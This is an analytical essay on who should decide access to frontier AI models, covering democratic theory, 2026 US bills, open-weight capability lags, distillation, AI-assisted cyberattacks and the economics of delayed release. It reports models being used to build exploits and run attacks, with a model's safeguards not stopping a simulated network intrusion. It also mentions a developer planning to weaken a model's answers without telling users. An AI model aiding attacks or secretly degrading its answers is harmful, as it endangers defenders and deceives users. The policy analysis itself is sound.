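The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for the oldest rival to democracy, rule by a minority that is supposedly better qualified than everyone else. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he argued that Americans had in effect handed decisions about nuclear weapons to such a group. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he wrote that guardians would have to know which goals are right, want to pursue those goals instead of their own interests, and know which means would work. Specialists have an advantage only in knowing which means would work, and usually in just one field.

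Suppose wider access to a model would bring a vaccine forward by a year but slightly raise the chance of an engineered epidemic. Biologists and engineers can estimate both effects, though not precisely. But they aren't trained to judge how much extra risk an earlier vaccine is worth, and the people who might die from the delay or from an epidemic have at least as good a claim to decide.

Dahl accepted leaving decisions to experts but objected to giving up the final say. Patients, for example, usually follow their doctors' advice but can find another doctor. His view is therefore compatible with some control by developers or security agencies, because a legislature could let either of them choose cyber defenders as long as it set the terms and could take the power back. The secret review of new models under Executive Order 14409 is harder to reconcile with his view because, although an elected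 president ordered it, voters can't judge rules they aren't allowed to read.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher called science "well-ordered" when it addresses the questions that citizens would choose after learning from experts what research could achieve and listening to one another's needs. He contrasted this with following people's first preferences, which may rest on mistakes or ignore other people's needs. Access to frontier models affects which research gets done, so the same ideal can apply to decisions about access. Informed citizens might decide, for example, that cancer researchers should get a new model early even if this slightly increases the risk of misuse.

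But this is only an ideal, and any company or agency could claim that its choices are the ones informed citizens would make. Dahl's point about the final say helps correct this, because people can check such a claim only if there is a real procedure.

Kitcher also doubted that legal bans were a good way to stop harmful research. He thought scientists should not do some studies of group differences, because the results would probably hurt already disadvantaged people. But he feared that a ban would make people suspect the authorities of hiding the truth. Secret limits on AI can cause similar suspicion, as Anthropic found when it planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users.

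### What each public body could decide

| Body | What it could decide about access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Which harms justify a restriction, who may impose one and what reasons they must give | It passes and amends laws slowly |
| Independent agency | Where to set technical thresholds and whether a particular model meets them | Voters control it only indirectly |
| Court | Whether officials followed the law and had enough evidence | It acts only when someone brings a case |
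| Citizens' assembly | How to weigh competing values, such as earlier cures against a higher risk of misuse | It can usually only advise |

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. Dahl proposed something similar, a "minipopulus" of about 1,000 citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year. Seger and colleagues think such a group has a better claim to speak for the public than an open consultation, where people decide for themselves whether to take part. They also discuss bodies that bring together companies, academics and campaigners, such as the Partnership on AI, which had produced only non-binding agreements when they wrote.

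These bodies can share the work, but legislators have to decide how much to keep for themselves. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The energy secretary could propose changing which models the law covers, but the change would need Congress's approval. This would give elected politicians more control but make the law harder to update.

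#### Polls and public deliberation

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In an NBC exit poll from the November midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

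These results show that many people want the government to do more, but neither is about who should be able to use frontier models. Someone who wants more regulation might want officials to restrict the best models or to stop companies from keeping them to themselves.

AI companies have organised public deliberation too. Meta ran national and international pilots and then a nearly global exercise, according to Seger and colleagues. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. That exercise did not cover who should have access to the model. A company that sponsors a deliberation also chooses the question and can ignore the conclusions.

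In 2024, the US Commerce Department invited comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of experts from several fields, replied with *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024). It recommended a general bias towards openness, with short delays and tests matched to the risk of a release. Advice like this is much more useful to an official than a yes or no in a poll, but most people who answer such consultations already follow the subject.

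A citizens' assembly could give a more representative answer if it had concrete choices to make. For example, it could consider whether hospitals should get a model for finding software flaws before banks do, or how long a delay the public would accept in return for better tests.

### The bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main safety measures would require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. The draft relied on fines and court orders to enforce these duties and had no separate emergency power to stop a dangerous model.

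Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into smaller bills. The safety rules went into the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, which does have an emergency power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic proposed a testing system like the US aviation regulator's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

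In October Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other agency could halt a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that three senators, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

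De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about any review of frontier models:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

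De Mooy wrote these questions for the secret framework under the executive order, but they are also a good way to test a law.

#### Coverage

The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins and so predict whether the law will apply. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Anthropic's June framework had a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, according to Quartz (2026).

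De Mooy accepts a computing threshold as a first screen but not as a measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and a small amount of further training can add new ones. De Mooy therefore wants regulators to test for dangerous abilities as well and to update the criteria. The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because the official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it. Congress would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

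#### Time limits

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order restricting a model that appeared to present an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings about the current facts. De Mooy recommends that a model be unrestricted by default when the time for review runs out, and the Act's emergency orders follow this rule. The Act has no waiting period before ordinary releases.

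The FRONTIER Act treats a single incident as catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises them as very high and notes that the draft leaves out harms such as fraud. The draft covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as theft, extortion or violence by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

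The Act also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, which is a form of the marginal risk test. But information from other AI models doesn't count as available elsewhere. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June was that rival models could find the same software flaws, so that defence would not fit this exclusion. The company could still argue that the help was publicly available, because the Act's definition of weapons assistance leaves out publicly available help.

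#### Who gets access

The bills cover the choice of users least. An order under the FRONTIER Act could apply to particular people, purposes or ways of using a model, so the Secretary could limit a dangerous model to security firms. But the Act has no criteria for choosing the firms and doesn't regulate who gets a new model early. A developer that shared a model under confidentiality for security reasons could delay its public report on the model if it sent the report to the Commerce Department. A project like Glasswing could therefore continue with Anthropic choosing the partners.

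Section 311 of the June draft is an exception, because in it Congress itself would name a group of outsiders who should have access. It would require large developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work, and it would allow the government to pay for repairs. The money matters as much as the access, since by May maintainers had fixed only a small share of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

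#### Appeals

A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Commerce Department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The department would also have to show the developer the information it relied on and prove that it had adequate evidence. Anthropic didn't have these protections in June. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, while De Mooy wants developers to be able to appeal to another authority.

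Under the Act, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary made it final. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end before a court examined it. Anthropic's draft would protect developers better, because a judge would have to agree before the government could suspend a model. However, officials would have to win a court case while the danger was imminent.

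Only the developer could request a hearing at the Commerce Department. A hospital or research group that lost access because of an order would have to rely on the developer, which might have other priorities, to argue its case.

#### Public information

The Commerce Department would have to publish final orders and explain any redactions. It would have to send provisional orders to Congress within three days but would not have to publish them. De Mooy wants prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

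The FRONTIER Act would also forbid anyone in the executive branch, including the President, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some of the improvised methods that officials used in 2026. But it might not have prevented the June order, because officials could have said they were acting for another reason, such as keeping the models from foreign military intelligence.

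### Expertise and speed

A public process can set the acceptable level of risk and leave the testing to specialists. Critics say that most voters and legislators can't tell whether a model could help someone make a virus, but with this division of work they don't need to. The government does need specialists who don't work for the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that most of what would make OpenAI's proposed system work doesn't exist yet, including threshold definitions and the organisations that would assess models, so policymakers would have to build much of it.

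The June draft would give the Commerce Department's testing centre up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries. This funding is less than it costs to develop a single leading model. It could pay for a capable team of testers, but they would still depend on developers for access and information.

Slowness is a more serious problem. Eleven bills from the June package passed the House Science Committee in July, but the full House had not voted on any of them by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that by December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Even if the act passed, developers would have a year to publish their safety plans, and several companies would probably release new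 models in that time.

A legislature can partly make up for this by deciding in advance who may act quickly. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it, so an official could act as fast as the Commerce Secretary did in June but would have to follow rules that Congress had debated. Until the law exists, developers and officials will make the decisions, and supporters of a public process can reasonably ask them to publish their criteria and keep records that a later regulator could check.

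### Secrets that the public can't debate

Some evidence about a model would be dangerous to publish, such as working instructions for a weapon or the name of a spy who has seen an enemy's plans. But the public can debate many of the rules without that evidence. For example, citizens don't need to see a working cyberattack to decide whether water companies should get defensive tools before banks do.

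The public needs to know that someone made a decision and who it was. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written record of each important decision, naming the person responsible and showing whether anyone challenged the decision beforehand. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Officials could classify a record's contents but could not conceal its existence.

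Having a supervisor review the secret evidence would make it harder to hide a decision, but outsiders would still have to trust the supervisor's judgement. The FRONTIER Act relies on Congress for some of this supervision and lets the Secretary add classified material to the reports Congress receives. The Act's hearing rules may cause difficulty, because they require the Secretary to give the developer all the information behind an order, with no stated exception for classified intelligence. An official might have to choose between revealing a source and leaving out the best evidence.

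### Industry influence

Companies can also shape a public process to suit themselves. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones, and then circulated a bill for its own regulation. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but evaluators that wanted more work would still have a reason to please those companies.

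The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the override is consistent with that position only if Anthropic's own proposal is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

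Regulators can fail even when the law gives them enough power. Seger and colleagues cite the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as an example of the harm one company can do by cutting costs. But BP was drilling with a federal agency's permission. The government broke up that agency after the spill, partly because it collected revenue from the industry whose safety it was supposed to supervise. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, since it promotes American technology companies and would also regulate them.

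The risk of lobbying doesn't make control by developers more attractive, because a company that sets its own rules doesn't need to lobby anyone. In Congress, rivals and critics can at least compare the bills and object to particular clauses. The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and calls for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report on their independence every year. A citizens' assembly would be harder to lobby because its members serve only once, though companies could still try to influence which experts it hears.

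### Which public counts

American lawmakers answer to American voters, but a flaw found with an American model can put a hospital in Kenya at risk. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that existing democratic institutions work only within the borders of democratic countries. They suggest that organisers could choose an assembly by lottery from the whole world. This assembly could claim to represent the people affected, but it could not make an American company obey its decisions.

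Dahl thought democratic theory could not settle who belongs to "the people". A vote on the question would require a list of voters, and drawing up the list would already answer it.

The American proposals mostly do not address this problem. Anthropic (2026) wrote its framework mainly for the US federal government and encouraged other countries to adapt it. The June draft would have American officials work on technical standards with coalitions of like-minded governments, but the criteria for joining include a high level of scientific and technological development. That could exclude poorer countries, which often have the fewest resources to fix flaws in their systems before attackers find them.

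## Whether restriction slows the spread of capability and reduces harm

All four positions depend on how capability spreads. Developers and security agencies can justify withholding a model only if doing so keeps it from dangerous people for long enough to matter. Advocates of open research expect others to catch up quickly, and think defenders lose more than attackers in the meantime. A public body would have to decide who is right, probably model by model.

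### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

After OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, several researchers who published similar models justified doing so with reasoning from computer security. People who find a software flaw usually warn its maker and then tell the public, because openness leads to repairs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether this reasoning also works for AI.

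Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. It therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. A new idea is most useful to experts who had almost found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

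Defenders benefit from disclosure if they learn something new, a good fix exists and people can put it in place cheaply. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and owners could fully solve the problem only by giving up master keys. Disclosing nuclear technology helps defenders even less, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

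Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often less like software than people assumed. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. But they considered only security, and a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing for its benefits to science or the economy.

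AI is also making software harder to defend. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM 5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A published fix has always shown attackers where a flaw is. If they can now exploit it within days, openness helps defenders only when users get updates sooner than that.

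### Marginal risk and its baseline

Even knowledge that helps attackers may add little to what they already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
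3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but they did not show on their own that open-weight models increased it.

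Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. They judged it low for finding software flaws, since attackers had used automated tools for years. Their judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and use them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically, but the evidence from 2026 is quite different.

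The six steps also leave out the benefits of a release, the downsides of not releasing, and risks nobody has thought of yet. Kapoor and colleagues say the framework is therefore not enough to decide whether to release a model.

It is also hard to decide what to compare a release with. A developer may say that its model adds little risk because a competitor's is nearly as good. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a similar excuse, that someone else will soon publish the same research, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that raises the expected damage from cyberattacks by 2%. Each contribution is small, but together they raise the damage by about 10%. A developer controls only its own 2%, so it can reasonably base its decision on marginal risk. A government writing a rule for all five should consider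 the total, although its rule may not reach developers abroad.

### Routes by which capability spreads

Competitors can rediscover a secret method. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI announced its first, o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Launching o1 necessarily revealed that such a model was possible, which helps a competitor decide where to use its computing power. Keeping the method secret delayed a capable competitor by a few months at most.

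Rules about who may use a model don't stop staff from taking methods to a new employer, as many former DeepMind researchers could. But such moves mainly spread skill among companies that already build advanced models, so a criminal group doesn't benefit until one of those companies releases something.

Developers can make distillation harder by restricting access to their models. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek, reportedly owe part of their success to distillation, which requires more or less unrestricted use of a competitor's model. Leicht expects this to lead to identity checks and tighter default access, which would also inconvenience honest customers.

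In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable 5, explained some of K3's abilities but far from all of them. K3 was also the largest open-weight model so far. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, which left little time to copy it.

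The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. K3 may be weak at hacking because a distilled model learns from the answers it sees, and Fable 5's safeguards block many answers about hacking. If so, safeguards on a hosted model also limit what its imitators learn. The late arrival of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 suggests that better protection against distillation can also slow imitators down.

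A competitor or spy agency that stole model weights could skip all this work. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, but copies soon spread online, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. A spy agency would be more likely to keep a stolen model to itself. The victim might not notice the theft or might not want to admit it, so public evidence probably understates how often weights are stolen. Tighter restrictions also make a stolen copy more valuable.

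Open-weight release is the easiest route to measure because it happens in public. It also reaches the most people, including those who could never rediscover, distil or steal a model.

### How far open-weight models are behind

The latest measurements are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the engineer Sebastian Raschka (2026), which scores models on one fixed version of a general index so that results from different years are comparable. It defines an open-weight model's lag as the time between the public release of the first closed model with at least the same score and the public release of the open-weight model's weights.

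Most major open-weight models were two to six months behind the closed frontier on release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026.

An open-weight model's lag is smallest on the day it is released and grows until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 by then led with 368.

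Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview about two months before the company offered the public any model of that class. A company's private lead over open-weight models is therefore longer than the measured gap, which shrinks when a company holds back a model.

Other methods give roughly similar answers. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models. It compared the length of the tasks that models complete half the time and put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

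*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, or train it on the questions by accident, so the private results may be a better guide to how models perform on new tasks.

For many of the restrictions of 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models matters most in hacking. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks and a few simulated networks. It considered the network results weaker evidence, since a model with enough hacking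 skill might still fail by losing track of a long plan.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Scores on a fixed general index on release day | Mostly 2–6 months |
| Epoch AI | An index of many tests, averaged since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task completed half the time | 4.4 months |
| AISI, in The Decoder | 70 separate cyber tasks | About 4 months |
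| AISI, in The Decoder | Attacks on simulated networks | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Closed models' lead over open models shrank and then partly returned. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that, on the tests Mozilla tracks, closed models led by about 8 percentage points in January 2024, had almost no lead in February 2025, and led by 3.3 points in mid-2026.

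A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

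But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. An attacker can try again cheaply. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The simulation had no defenders, though, and a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

Not everyone who can download these models can run them. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Most people would have to use a hosting company, which could in principle monitor them. Tom's Hardware points out that the open-weight models that fit on a single server are considerably further behind.

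We can't tell from these lags how much restriction slows followers down, because followers also have fewer chips and less experience. They would probably be somewhat behind even if the leaders published everything.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Attackers had combined software for testing network security with cheap open-weight models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action.

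Attackers using AI looked for systems exposed to the internet and exploited basic weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than new flaws. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that AI made these attacks much faster, and that the rise in attacks coincided with the appearance of free automated testing tools. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

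This is good evidence that people misuse open-weight models, but weaker evidence of marginal risk. Without those models, some attackers would have gone to the resellers and others might have given up, and the published accounts don't include how many used each. Restricting the best closed models wouldn't have prevented attacks that relied on cheap models and old weaknesses. Better passwords and fewer exposed systems would have prevented many of these attacks, but organisations had neglected these precautions for years. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a good defence existed, but getting people to adopt it was difficult.

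Open-weight models also save effort for capable attackers. The NCSC's annual report says Russian hackers adapt and retrain these models instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the agency expects AI to increase the scale of known attack methods more than it produces new kinds of flaw.

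Attackers misuse hosted models as well. ISACA, an association of security professionals, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude to carry out 80–90% of each operation. Such cases are hard to compare with misuse of open-weight models because, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes, Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. More skilled attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched.

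#### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to make an open-weight model less useful to attackers before releasing it. Moonshot removed hacking material from the data and practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the model's general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

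The reduction in hacking skill is real but small compared with the model's overall progress. The previous model scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase. Much of a model's hacking ability apparently comes from general coding skill, and removing that skill would ruin the product.

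A DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored 85.7% on what appears to be the same test, in results that IT之家 reproduces. If attackers could use DeepSeek's model freely, Moonshot's decision therefore limited what they could get less than the drop from 90.5% suggests. People who download K3.1 Pro can also train it on hacking material, although this probably takes more work than removing a refusal.

### When restriction drives users elsewhere

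Restrictions may also send people to models that nobody monitors. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who can't get access through a supervised service turn to unofficial tools, foreign providers and illegal suppliers. Governments and developers then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk may not fall.

Gomes relies mainly on analogies. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their employers had banned. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that more harm follows, since an employee may use a banned chatbot for something harmless like writing a report.

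In two more direct examples from security work, safeguards or access limits pushed defenders towards models with fewer restrictions. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company turned to closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used Zhipu's open-weight GLM instead, according to @IT. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, explains that the security firm Hacktron began testing open-weight models because it feared losing closed ones to export controls or hidden safeguards.

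Customers in general have moved toward Chinese models too. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, customers used models from the top American and Chinese laboratories about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which would give the latter about 64% of the combined total. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes part of the Chinese models' growth to unpredictable US decisions about access. But price probably matters more for many customers, since a typical test task cost $2.75 with Fable and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model.

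Gomes limits the argument to restriction "without governed alternatives". If a government offers affordable access through monitored cloud services, more people will stay on them, though determined attackers will still leave. Gomes also accepts that the same weights that help poorer countries use AI let other people remove its safeguards. So the argument is about how to restrict access, and doesn't show that restriction always fails. An attacker who moves to an open-weight model is harder to monitor but, for now, usually has a weaker model.

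### What a delay is worth

If competitors catch up within months, restriction mostly delays the spread of capability, and its value depends on what defenders do in that time. Project Glasswing was based on the same reasoning. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Once attackers have the model, each flaw still open at the start of a month causes $100,000 of damage that month. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, defenders repair 200 flaws a month. Attackers can use 1,000 flaws in the first month, then 800, 600, 400 and 200, causing $300 million of damage in total.

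Now suppose the developer gives the model only to selected partners for four months before releasing it. Fewer defenders are at work, so they repair 100 flaws a month instead of 200. Scientists lose $25 million worth of research a month, or $100 million in total. When attackers get the model, 600 flaws remain, and these cause $120 million of damage before defenders repair them. Including the lost research, the total cost is $220 million, $80 million less than with immediate release.

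| Policy and outcome | Damage from attacks | Research forgone | Compared with immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | $300 million | None | |
| Four-month delay, 100 repairs a month | $120 million | $100 million | $80 million better |
| Four-month delay, 25 repairs a month | $250 million | $100 million | $50 million worse |
| Four-month delay, 100 repairs a month, but attackers steal the model after one month | $360 million | $100 million | $160 million worse |

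The delay breaks even when partners repair 50 flaws a month. If they repaired none, the same attacks would still happen, four months later. The backlog of flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers suggests that slow repair is a realistic worry.

Theft makes a delay worse than immediate release because attackers have the model while most defenders don't. But if the developer noticed the theft at once and released the model to everyone after the first month, the damage would be $250 million and the lost research $25 million, a total still $25 million lower than with immediate release. A restriction should therefore end when attackers get an equivalent model, but a developer may not know when this happens, or may have commercial reasons to keep the restriction.

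The result also depends on the value of research. If the lost research were worth $50 million a month instead of $25 million, even the successful delay would be $20 million worse than immediate release. Nobody has measured these quantities well, and it is much harder to count researchers whose work never happened than to count flaws.

The calculation would be different for a model that helped someone design a virus. Defenders can't patch people's immune systems as they patch software, and a vaccine may take much longer than four months. A short delay would then do little good unless people used it to build other defences, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders. The possible harm is also far greater, which is a reason to restrict such a model for longer, but the restriction only works if no comparable open-weight model appears in the meantime.

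## Who should see safety research

When a company withholds a model that is good at hacking, defenders may gain time. It is less obvious who gains when a company withholds a test for dangerous behaviour or a method for preventing it. A disaster caused by one company's model would also harm people who aren't its customers, so even rivals have an interest in each other's safety.

People can want tight limits on powerful models and still want every developer to have the best safety methods. But some of those methods also make models more capable, and some safety findings describe weaknesses that attackers could use.

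### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good, like clean air, if it is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can be kept from using it). Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good because everyone benefits from it and nobody can be excluded. A safety method is also non-rival, but its owner can exclude others by keeping it secret, which makes it a club good.

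Markets usually supply too little of a public good. A developer pays the full cost of its safety research but gets only part of the benefit, and it can hope to use others' research for free. Some actors are large enough to provide a public good anyway, because their own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. A leading AI company may be in that position, since one disaster could damage the whole industry.

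This theory gives governments a reason to fund safety research and developers a reason to share it. It gives less guidance when a safety measure also advances capability or depends on it, which Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement, because publishing such work spreads both the safety measure and the capability.

### How a safety method improved the product

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it partly because people often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, but can say which of two results is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips in less than an hour.

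OpenAI later applied the method to language models in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. People compare several of the model's answers. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version produced in step 1.

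The reward model learns scores that predict people's choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.
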